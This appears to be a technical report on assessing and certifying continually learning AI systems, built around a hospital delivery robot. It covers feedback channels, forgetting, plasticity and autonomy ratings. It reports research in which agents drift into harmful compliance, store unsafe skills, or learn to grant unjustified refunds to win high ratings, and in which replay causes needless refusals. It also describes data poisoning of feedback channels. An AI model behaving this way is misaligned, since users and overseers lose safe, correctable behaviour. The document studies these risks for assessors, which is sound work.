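The loss is then L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar), the distance between the model's prediction and the hidden part. For the robot, x_in could be the last ten seconds of scans and x_tar the next second. Each error adjusts the weights by the usual gradient step, and after a few weeks the model predicts how people move through the corridor. If the speed model uses those predictions, the robot's speed changes even though no one corrected it or defined a reward.

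The targets here are real measurements, so the method can't simply confirm its own predictions. But people still have to design G, and Dupoux and colleagues note that a model that only observes struggles to tell correlation from causation. The robot's own behaviour makes this worse. If staff start pushing beds through another corridor because the robot drives fast in this one, the scans show an emptier corridor, the model predicts fewer people, and the robot speeds up again. The AI Act has a rule about such feedback loops.

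Some systems go further and label the data themselves. A classifier that gives a scene a 70% chance of being "clear" takes "clear" as the correct answer and trains on it. If z is the model's score for "clear" and p the probability computed from it, the update is

z_new = z + η(1 − p)

whether or not the scene was clear. With a step size of 1, the model's confidence in that scene goes from 70% to 76%, and after five such updates it is 87%. No new evidence has arrived. If the corridor was in fact busy, the error has become harder to correct, and it now looks more trustworthy to any check that relies on confidence. The trouble comes from rounding 70% up to a certain label. A model that used its own output unrounded would find no gap between prediction and target, and nothing would change.

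Developers usually accept self-assigned labels only above a confidence threshold, but this still lets through confident mistakes, which are the dangerous ones. It is safer to keep collecting labels from outside the system. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) describes an industrial robot arm that does this as it learns to sort objects from human demonstrations, one example at a time. When its model is confident, the robot acts alone. Otherwise, it prompts a person to do the task and learns from the result. Rimawi measures performance by how often the robot acts alone, which is reasonable for a factory that wants to save labour. An assessor would also need the error rate, because the robot would act alone more often even if its model had become confident in its mistakes.

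Test-time adaptation is a third use of unlabelled data. Zweiger and colleagues describe test-time training as temporarily changing the model's weights in response to the input it has just received. Errors can't accumulate from one input to the next as long as the weights are properly reset, so an assessor should test the reset.

All of these methods can also mistake a fault in the sensor for a change in the world. A simple model of a sensor is

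x = mw + b

where w is the true distance, x is the reading, m is the sensor's scale and b its offset. The learning software sees only x. Suppose the scanner slips out of calibration and m rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so that everything appears 10% further away. People seem to leave more room, and the speed model learns that the corridor allows a higher speed. The readings would look the same if the hospital had really widened the corridor, so no amount of further data from this scanner can settle the question.

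Rimawi's experiments come closest to testing this. His team darkened the robot's surroundings or, as an attacker might, applied a filter that redistributes the brightness of the camera images. The robot's performance dropped, although the objects stayed the same. Performance recovered as the robot learned from new demonstrations under the changed conditions. When the disturbance ended, performance dropped again, which Rimawi attributes to catastrophic forgetting. The model had adapted to the altered images, so the return to normal images acted as a new disturbance.

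To tell the two cases apart, the system needs a measurement that does not depend on the sensor. The robot could scan a fixed plate exactly two metres from its charging dock every time it recharges. If the scanner reads 2.2 metres, the software can stop learning from it. If the software has kept older versions, it can also discard the updates made since the last correct reading.

### Which channel decides the speed

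In the robot all three channels act on the same number. Take the corridor where the preferred speed is 1.0 metres per second. The nurse's correction says 0.6, the reward for short delivery times favours 1.2, and the software's own label, computed from its current output, says 1.0. A reward doesn't really name a speed, but for the arithmetic it is enough to treat 1.2 as the speed at which the reward is highest. Each update moves the speed by 0.1 times the gap:

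| Channel | Value it favours (m/s) | Speed after one update from 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's correction | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Delivery-time reward | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Self-assigned label | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A single update from the nurse has the most influence, twice as much as one from the reward. But she corrects the robot once, while the reward arrives after every trip. After 100 reward updates, the speed is 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.9^100, which is 1.2 to four decimal places. One correction then lowers it to 1.14. If every trip uses this corridor, the speed returns to 1.19 after 22 more trips, which take less than nine hours at sixty deliveries a day. The nurse's correction has therefore almost disappeared by her next shift.

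Over a longer period, the speed settles around a weighted average:

average speed = Σ n_k η_k y_k / Σ n_k η_k

where n_k is the number of updates per day from channel k, η_k is its step size and y_k is the value it favours. The self-assigned label drops out, since it only repeats the current speed. With sixty rewards and one correction a day, the average is 1.19. Nobody at the manufacturer or the hospital decided that delivery time should outrank the nurses. It followed from the number of events.

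By the same formula, a correction would need 300 times the step size of a reward to hold the average at 0.7 with one correction a day. If the correction keeps its step of 0.1, the reward's step falls to about 0.0003, and the robot then needs five weeks to close half of any gap it learns about from its trips. It is probably better to treat the nurse's entry as a limit that the reward can't override until an authorised person lifts it.

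Dupoux and colleagues propose a System M that would make such choices explicitly. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or battery level, without handling the raw data. In response, it would open and close the paths that carry data to the learning parts. For example, it could switch a system from acting to learning, replay stored experience, or ignore a noisy sensor. They propose fixing its rules in advance, as evolution did for animals.

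A fixed controller would suit certification because an assessor could examine it before release and rely on it not to change. However, Dupoux and colleagues offer only a blueprint, and they say that current AI has only fragments of such a controller. The controller would also depend on signals from the parts it controls. If a model has reinforced its own errors, its reported uncertainty will be low, and a fixed rule that treats low uncertainty as a sign of accuracy will let it continue.

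Their analysis also explains why the channels are hard to separate. Observation gives the acting part information about the world and sometimes part of its reward, such as a bonus for visiting places where predictions were poor. Action in turn determines what can be observed. A scanner fault can therefore affect the speed through the reward, and an assessor who checks each channel alone may miss it.

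### Tampering and the channel register

Anyone who can influence a feedback channel can influence the weights. Deliberately feeding false data into a system's training is called data poisoning, and when a system learns continually, an attacker can do this without access to the manufacturer's computers. Suppose the robot has learned to drive at 0.6 metres per second outside a ward, and a person at its unlocked screen repeatedly enters "1.2". After 17 entries the speed is 1.1 metres per second, because the update rule processes them in the same way as corrections by a nurse.

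Poisoning works through the other channels too. A person who keeps blocking one corridor slows trips through it, and the route model will learn to avoid that corridor. Rimawi's image filter represents an attack through the camera. Groups of users can poison the ratings by agreeing to vote the same way.

The main drawback of the defences is somewhat slower learning. If the software counts only one correction per person per shift, the 17 entries take 17 shifts, but so do 17 honest ones. The hospital could immediately accept corrections that lower the robot's speed and hold back those that raise it until a second person confirms them. An attacker can still slow the robot down, which matters if it is carrying a blood sample for an emergency, but a slow robot is easier to notice and less dangerous than a fast one.

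An assessor should demand a register that lists every channel through which events can change the learned parts. For the robot, with illustrative figures, it might look like this:

| Source | Volume | Delay | Who can tamper | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections on the robot's screen | About 1 a day | Seconds to hours after the event | Anyone who can reach the unlocked screen | 0.1 of the gap; 1 in 61 of the updates with any pull |
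| Delivery-time reward | 60 a day | End of the trip, about 10 minutes | Anyone who blocks corridors or holds lifts; whoever writes the reward | 0.1 of the gap; 60 in 61 of the updates with any pull |
| Laser scanner record | Continuous, summarised once a trip | None | Anyone who can touch the scanner or place reflective objects; also dirt and wear | 0.1 of the error in predicted crowding, which feeds the speed model |
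| Self-assigned speed label | 60 a day | None | Nobody directly; anyone who can alter the inputs | 0.1 of the gap, which is zero unless the software rounds the label |

The source column has to name the event that produced the feedback, because "user feedback" is too vague. For example, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference's summary of a talk from Cursor, users send ratings and comments, which the company sorts into weaknesses for future versions to address, and its engineers report further failures from their own daily use. Feedback that people read and sort before anyone trains on it carries different risks from an accept or reject decision that goes straight into a reward, so each belongs on its own line.

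A channel's influence on the learning depends on both how much feedback it supplies and how heavily the system weights that feedback, as the nurse's correction showed. The supplier should report each channel's share of the total influence over a typical week, using logs if the system is already in use.

The longer feedback takes to arrive, the more versions a system goes through before a bad result is known. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and they expect longer waits as tasks grow longer. If a ward complains after a week, the robot is 420 updates past the version that caused the complaint. The software therefore needs to record which version was acting at the time of every event, or the feedback will be attributed to the wrong one. Slow consequences also tend to influence learning less than fast ones, as OpenAI found when it relied on short-term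 ratings.

The tampering column should list accidents as well as attackers, because a dirty lens and a malicious visitor can produce the same data. It should also include the people who write the reward and set the step sizes. They have more influence over what the robot learns than anyone in the corridor, and their changes to either may never appear in a log of updates.

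## Checking what an update does to abilities the system already had

An update can damage a system even when the feedback behind it is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. A neural network's abilities share the same weights, so a month of correct lessons from busy surgical corridors can make the robot worse at driving past the children's ward. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still have it.

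### One weight and two tasks

The simplest example is a model with a single weight w. Task A has the loss (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Task B has the loss (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. If the model has learned A perfectly and then trains only on B, gradient steps move w from 1 to −1. The loss on B falls from 4 to 0, and the loss on A rises from 0 to 4. Training on B never computes the loss on A, so the developers get no warning.

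One remedy is to penalise the model for leaving its old setting. With an added penalty of (w − 1)², training minimises (w + 1)² + (w − 1)² = 2w² + 2. The weight stops at 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. If a factor λ multiplies the penalty, the weight stops at (λ − 1)/(λ + 1):

| λ | Final w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
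| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

This is the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). It is unavoidable with only one weight, because the tasks require conflicting values for that weight.

A larger network has more room to learn a new task without losing an old one, but it helps to know which weights the old task needs. Suppose task A has the loss (w₁ − 1)² and ignores a second weight w₂, while task B has the loss (w₁ + w₂ + 1)². After learning A, the model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Plain training on B moves both weights equally, to 0 and −1, which solves B but leaves a loss of 1 on A. Adding an equal penalty for changing either weight, (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², gives a loss of 0.44 on each task. Penalizing changes to w₁ alone leads to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, where both losses are zero.

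### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is the loss on B, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after training on A, and F_i measures how much A depends on that weight. Each weight behaves as if a spring were pulling it back toward its old value, and F_i sets the spring's stiffness.

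The formula comes from Bayes' rule. For data from two independent tasks,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is −L_B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term, log p(θ | A), contains all the information from the old data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on the old weights, treating each weight separately. The logarithm of a bell curve is a negative square, which gives the penalty.

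F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, and software can calculate it from ordinary gradients. In the one-weight example the second derivative is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w − 1)². In the two-weight example F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, and EWC finds the solution that satisfies both tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the old tasks better but kept the network from learning new ones. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. They also had one network learn ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without EWC, its total score across the ten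 games stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games but did not reach the scores of ten separate networks.

To find the reason, they added noise to the weights that F had marked as irrelevant. This should have had no effect, but it hurt the score as much as noise in the directions EWC permits. A low F_i is therefore an estimate, and an assessor shouldn't accept it as proof that a weight is safe to change. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks and slightly impairs new learning.

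EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed these numbers at each change of task. The robot's experience has no such boundaries, so its manufacturer would have to choose which version to protect, and the certified one is the obvious choice.

### Replay and separate modules

Replay keeps examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into the new training data. With equal shares of A and B, the one-weight model again stops at 0, while the two-weight model reaches the solution with no loss on either task. Replay doesn't require estimating how important each weight is. It often protects earlier abilities better than EWC, probably because it uses the real loss on old examples rather than an approximation.

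Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the memory needed for stored examples grows with the number of tasks. The old data may also be unavailable. A hospital may not be allowed to keep recordings of patients for years, and *GR-SAP* (2026) notes that the original safety training data is often unavailable even for open language models. It proposes having the model generate substitute examples. Neither real nor generated examples protect an ability they don't cover, and rare situations are the most likely to be missing.

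Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each new task. The popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices beside a frozen model. Removing the add-on restores the old behaviour exactly, as long as nobody has merged it into the model. EWC and replay can't guarantee this. However, modules accumulate, and something has to select the right one for each input. Transformer also says that LoRA suits small changes but can't handle large new skills.

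While the add-on is active, it also changes the output on old inputs. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training, even on harmless school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety behaviour of two language models.

### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose plasticity, which means that it learns new tasks less and less well. In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues formed thousands of tasks, such as telling cats from houses, from pairs of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. All tasks were about equally hard, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

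Averaged over 30 runs, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, about the simplest kind of learner. Another experiment added image classes five at a time, up to 100. At first, the incrementally trained network beat one retrained from scratch, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated four-legged robot had to relearn its walk whenever the floor's friction changed, and with a standard reinforcement learning method it did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

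Many units in the networks had stopped responding, and the weights had kept growing. Dohare and colleagues got good results from shrinking all weights slightly at each step, with or without added random noise. Their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best. It occasionally resets the least-used units to random starting values, but sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they have no effect until training changes those weights. In the experiment with 100 classes, it reset roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 updates.

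How close a product is to this danger depends on how much training each update contains. Two thousand of the photograph tasks take 6 million gradient steps in total. If the robot took one step after each delivery, it would need more than 270 years to reach that number. If it took 3,000 steps after each delivery, as many as in one photograph task, it would need 33 days. The threshold will differ between networks, but the supplier should at least report the number of steps.

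On current evidence, larger networks only postpone the loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Models of every size lost plasticity. The larger ones lost it later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant, so a stable environment does not prevent it. These models are small by commercial standards, and it is not yet known whether the 2024 remedies still work in the largest models.

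### Safety behaviour under further training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other tasks can weaken this behaviour because it changes the same weights. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples and then on 5,000 harmless school maths problems. Afterwards, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful test requests. When they used film reviews instead of maths problems, it complied with only 6.2%, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

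Researchers treated this loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and tried the usual remedies. After the maths training, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) left compliance with harmful requests at 44.8%. Replay that also trained the model to reproduce its earlier output scores reduced compliance to 0.5%, but the maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. On a programming task, EWC did better for safety but cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

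The most useful experiment for an assessor is in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). Two models were trained on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders, and tested on 240 harmful requests. Average compliance with these requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama-3-8B. Scores on the earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average, so anyone who checked only those scores would have missed the rise in harmful compliance.

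The order of the updates also mattered. Llama's compliance rose to 10.4% after the science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. Testing an update only on the original model can therefore badly underestimate its effect after two other updates.

Replay had a side effect here that task scores also did not show. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed written refusals together with helpful answers to harmless prompts, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%, but its refusal of harmless requests that looked suspicious rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Training it instead to match the original model's output scores had much smaller effects, with 46.7% compliance and 18.1% needless refusal. This method also preserves the original model's faults. It kept the model's internal representation of refusal much closer to the original, so internal similarity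 is a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

Measurements show that harmless training weakens refusal, but researchers still disagree about why. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations that attribute the effect to a few unusual training examples, aggressive training settings or the shape of the loss around the safe solution. It proposes instead that training disrupts a mechanism that steers the output towards refusal. If forgetting is only one of the causes, methods that reduce forgetting may only partly solve the problem.

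### Safety behaviour under accumulated experience

An agent can lose safe behavior it already had even when its weights are frozen. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word "misevolution" for harmful drift in agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one test, a coding agent with frozen weights collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. It didn't fulfill every request it stopped refusing, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

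The timing of the decline differed between kinds of change. When models trained themselves on coding tasks they had written, tests at every tenth of 200 steps showed a gradual decline. A simulated customer service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then failed suddenly by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and afterwards relied on refunds to please customers. Quarterly testing might catch the gradual decline in time, but it would catch the sudden failure far too late.

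A different group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven language models with frozen weights that stored experience from harmless tasks only. All seven became less safe, both on the web and in a simulated household. With GPT-4o, for example, the agent carried out 29.0% of harmful household instructions, up from 21.2%.

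Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with neutral instructions of equal length. On the web tasks, GPT-4o's rate was 37% before experience was added, 51% with it and 38% with the neutral text, so the content of the experience was responsible for the rise. They attribute the effect to stored experience covering how to get things done but hardly ever when to stop. Safety did not recover as experience accumulated. Storing refusals as well improved safety, but the agents then refused harmless tasks.

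*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher case, in which nine of the 21 tasks in each series were malicious. The agents saved reusable skills as they worked. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method stored unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session that contained only harmless tasks. All the agents ran on the same language model, so the 21 results are not independent. Usefulness on harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17, so a buyer who ranked the methods by usefulness would have missed the risk.

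Undoing such damage is harder than deleting a note. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that experience becomes difficult to trace and selectively remove once an agent has rewritten it or built other skills on it.

### The list of protected abilities

EWC, replay and separate modules all reduce forgetting, and none of them shows that a particular ability has survived a particular update. Only a measurement does that. The procedure is simple:

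1. List every ability that must survive.
2. For each one, set aside a test set that the system never learns from.
3. Record the loss of the certified version on each set.
4. After every update, measure the loss on each set again and compare it with the recorded value.

The list should come from the hazards identified for the certificate and from past incidents. Each safety behaviour also needs an entry for its opposite. A language model must refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and the robot must slow down for people without stopping for every shadow. The list should also include the ability to learn. An engineer can test this by teaching a copy of the system a small new task and checking how well it learns, as the Vietnamese test did.

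Results must stay separate for each ability. Suppose the robot has gone a month without meeting an emergency team running with a bed. Its manufacturer tests the speed model on 1,000 recorded scenes and counts how often it picks a safe and sensible speed (all figures illustrative):

| Ability | Scenes | Correct, certified version | Correct, after 1,800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor traffic | 900 | 855 | 882 |
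| People on crutches or with walking frames | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Wet floors | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Emergency team with a bed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All scenes | 1,000 | 950 (95.0%) | 965 (96.5%) |

The average has improved by 1.5 points, and the robot no longer gives way to the emergency team. Weighting each ability equally would reveal the loss here, but not on a long list. With fifty abilities, one that drops from 100% to zero lowers the equal-weight average by two points, which small gains elsewhere can hide. (Ten scenes are also too few to establish a low failure rate, which is a matter of sample size.)

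The loss shows a decline earlier than the count of correct scenes does. If the speed limit near an emergency team is 0.6 metres per second and the system's chosen speed has increased from 0.3 to 0.5, all ten scenes still pass, but the loss has risen.

Each updated version has to be compared with the certified version, because small losses add up. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any update that lowers an ability's score by less than half a point compared with the version before it. Updates that each lower the score by a tenth of a point will all pass, and at sixty updates a day the score will fall six points in a day.

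Goodman and colleagues gave their image classifier a monitor with a test set for detecting forgetting. They needed one because live data arrives without correct answers, so nobody can measure accuracy on it directly. The test set must stay out of the replay memory, since a system that trains on its test scenes can do well on them and fail on others like them. Repeatedly adjusting the system until it passes also makes the test less reliable, though more slowly, so developers should replace some scenes from time to time.

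The system should lose some abilities. If the hospital closes a corridor, the robot no longer needs to know the right speed for it, and protecting that knowledge limits what else it can learn. A named person should decide when to remove an entry from the list of tested abilities and record why, because software that could remove entries could pass the test by shortening the list.

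## Assigning an autonomy level to a system that keeps learning

The harm a bad update can do depends partly on who can stop the new version. If an update leaves the delivery robot unable to give way to an emergency team, a porter walking beside it can press the stop button, but if the robot is working alone at night, nobody is there to stop it. Autonomy levels describe how a system and the people around it divide the work, and they help an authority decide how much evidence to demand. Most scales rate a system as designed, though, and whether it learns doesn't affect its level.

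### What the main scales measure

The best-known scale is for road vehicles. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) has six levels: 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation). The level depends on the roles the design gives to the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, both in driving and in taking over when something goes wrong. These roles may differ from what happens in use. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

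An SAE level depends only on the designed roles of the driver and the system, so a car that relearned its braking every night would keep its level as long as the driver's job stayed the same. SAE also rates the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can operate at different levels on the same day. Rating each feature separately would also suit learning systems, whose parts may differ a great deal.

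The April 2021 edition is still current, but a revision is under way. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the same scope text and is still in its first edition. ISO/SAE have marked it for revision, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists the project under the same title with a start date of August 2023.

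The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI in aviation into four levels (EASA, 2026). At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions, and at level 1 it supports a person's analysis or decisions. At level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The EASA levels describe the relation between the system and its human user, so learning doesn't affect them either. EASA deals with change under other headings, such as configuration control and monitoring for data drift. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance, which explores level 3 and adds reinforcement learning. A system trained with reinforcement learning can still have its weights frozen before it flies.

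For software agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no means of taking over.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
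5. An observer can watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. They discuss learning only as something that helps the agent do its work, noting that a level 3 agent may need a training period with its user to learn when a question is worth asking.

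### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents issued by an outside body that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To obtain one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to argue that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. The certificate would apply to one technical specification (for example, the model, prompts and tools) in one operating environment.

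A change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure with an updated agent and autonomy case, although Feng and colleagues allow a faster review for minor updates. In a continually learning system, the model changes at every update. Read literally, the rule would require the developer to renew the delivery robot's certificate 60 times a day. If each fast review took an hour, the reviewers would need 60 hours for each day of operation. This problem doesn't arise in Feng and colleagues' running example, which is an agent with a predefined model.

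The certifier could avoid this by writing the specification for the learning rule instead of the weights. One certificate would then cover every version the rule can produce, and the autonomy case would have to show that none of them exceeds the permitted level. That case is much harder to make, but it extends the FAA's advice to address the learning itself to cover autonomy.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", which creates another difficulty. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate stays below a threshold T, a standby user provides approvals, then advice, then more direct help until the agent reaches T. The least help the agent needs to reach T determines its level.

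Suppose T is 90%, and the robot completes 84% of test deliveries alone and 93% when staff deal with blockages (illustrative figures). The test puts it at level 4. A month later it has learned the corridors and completes 91% alone, so the same test puts it at level 5, although nobody has changed the design or the staff's duties. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which falls as the agent learns. A certifier who wants the level to remain a design decision also has to test whether the agent still stops and asks wherever the design requires it.

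### Definitions that include change

Other accounts define autonomy partly by a system's ability to change. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an autonomous system as one capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight.

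Very few systems meet the definition of autonomy. A driverless taxi doesn't, because it can't extend its service beyond its approved city or switch to deliveries by itself. Nor does the hospital robot, because a new speed for a corridor changes neither its goal nor its domain. Both belong on the standard's separate scale of automation, which has six steps from none to full. Certifiers can still use the definition as a warning, because a certificate holds only within the operational domain. If a system could extend that domain by itself, a level assigned beforehand would mean little.

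Gipiškis and colleagues use a taxonomy with five dimensions, adapted from earlier research. One dimension is "adaptability", or whether the system learns during operation. The others are whether a supervisor can see how the system gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system can adjust its links to its surroundings with help from others, and whether it can modify or copy itself. Combinations of these give six levels. A fixed, predictable, transparent system is at the bottom, an adaptable one is fourth, and one that modifies or copies itself is at the top.

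The taxonomy at least includes learning, but it has gaps. Gipiškis and colleagues describe every level from the third upward as transparent, so the scale has no place for opaque neural networks that learn in use, which are probably the most common kind of learning system. The levels are also a poor guide to danger, although Gipiškis and colleagues say that risks accumulate from one level to the next. A driverless car whose neural network doesn't learn in use could be at level 2, below a thermostat that records a household's routine in a readable table, which would be at level 4.

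Composite scores have a similar weakness. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) describes a 2015 framework by Hrabia and colleagues that measures learning, adaptation, perception, planning and decision making, then combines them into one normalised score. A machine that acts alone but never learns could get the same score as one that learns constantly but acts only with permission.

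### Systems that start their own learning

The delivery robot learns constantly, but engineers chose its feedback channels and wrote the rules. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a system that would make more of these choices itself. They call the approach self-initiated open-world continual learning and adaptation, or SOLA. "Open-world" means that the system will meet kinds of things that were absent from its training. In most continual learning research, engineers supply each new task together with its data. A SOLA agent would find the task and collect the data itself after release, in three steps:

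1. It detects that something is new.
2. It obtains labels and further examples, usually by asking somebody, and sets itself a learning task.
3. It learns the task incrementally, without retraining on everything it learned before.

One example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees a face it doesn't know, it welcomes the guest and asks for a name. If the guest answers "David", the robot takes some pictures, labels them "David" and learns to recognise him. On his next visit, it greets him by name.

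To detect novelty, the agent compares the new input x with each class D₁ to D_k that it has already learned. A function μ measures how far x is from a class, and the novelty score is the smallest of these distances:

μ(x, D) = min{μ(x, D₁), …, μ(x, D_k)}

The input counts as new if the score is at least a threshold γ. Suppose the robot knows three guests, a new face is at distances 4.1, 3.2 and 5.0 from them, and γ is 3. The score is the smallest distance, 3.2, so the robot asks for a name. If γ were 3.5, the robot would mistake the stranger for a guest it knows, and if γ were very low, it would keep asking regular guests for their names. So even here, the person who sets γ considerably influences how often the system learns.

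Liu, Mazumder and colleagues also count familiar things in unlikely places as new, such as a deer in a city street. A relevance module filters out novelties that don't matter to the job, so the hotel robot ignores new furniture and people without luggage. Another module describes the novelty in terms of what the agent already knows ("looks like a dog"), so that the agent can choose a response. If the module can't describe it, the agent falls back on a low-risk default. The hotel robot does nothing, and a car slows down or stops.

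When the agent doesn't know how to respond, it can ask a person, imitate others, experiment, or transfer what it learned in similar surroundings. A car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road might ask its passenger, who says it is tar. Or it might watch the car in front drive across safely, do the same, and remember the result. In both cases the agent finds its own tutor, which may be a poor one. The passenger may know nothing about road surfaces, and the car in front may have better tyres.

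The framework sensibly includes a risk module, but Liu, Mazumder and colleagues want that module to learn too. A car that slips once after many safe crossings of shiny black surfaces may become excessively cautious about all of them. It would be worse if a run of lucky crossings taught the module that such surfaces are safe. For certification, it would be better to freeze the risk module and let the rest of the system keep learning.

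SOLA is mostly a research programme. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues describe one implemented system, a chatbot called CML that learns new ways of phrasing a command while it talks to users. They acknowledge that researchers have done little work on building complete systems of this kind.

### Two ratings instead of one

Autonomy in acting determines who can stop a bad action before it does harm, while autonomy in learning determines who can stop a bad update before it affects the system's behaviour. The main reason to rate them separately, rather than on a single scale that has to ignore one or mix the two, is that they call for different safeguards and evidence.

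For acting, an assessor can use whatever scale the sector already has. For learning, four grades are enough to begin with:

| Autonomy in learning | Who decides what, when and from whom the system learns |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Nobody, because the learned parts do not change in use |
| Released | People decide on each new version, or approve the test that does |
| Rule-bound | The software updates itself under rules that people fixed in advance |
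| Self-directed | The system itself chooses what to learn, when to learn, or whom to learn from |

If parts of a system have different grades, the assessor should record each part and give the whole system the highest grade among the parts that affect safety. Four cases show what the second rating adds:

| System | Autonomy in acting | Autonomy in learning | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
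| Driverless taxi with fixed software | High | Frozen | Tests of the released version across its operational domain |
| Medical adviser that retrains every night | Low, since a doctor decides | Rule-bound | Tests of each night's version, and of whether doctors notice its errors |
| Hospital delivery robot | High between calls for help | Rule-bound | Limits on what any update can change, and tests of the result |
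| Office agent that picks its own tutors | Low, since a manager approves its actions | Self-directed | The rule by which it selects and trusts tutors |

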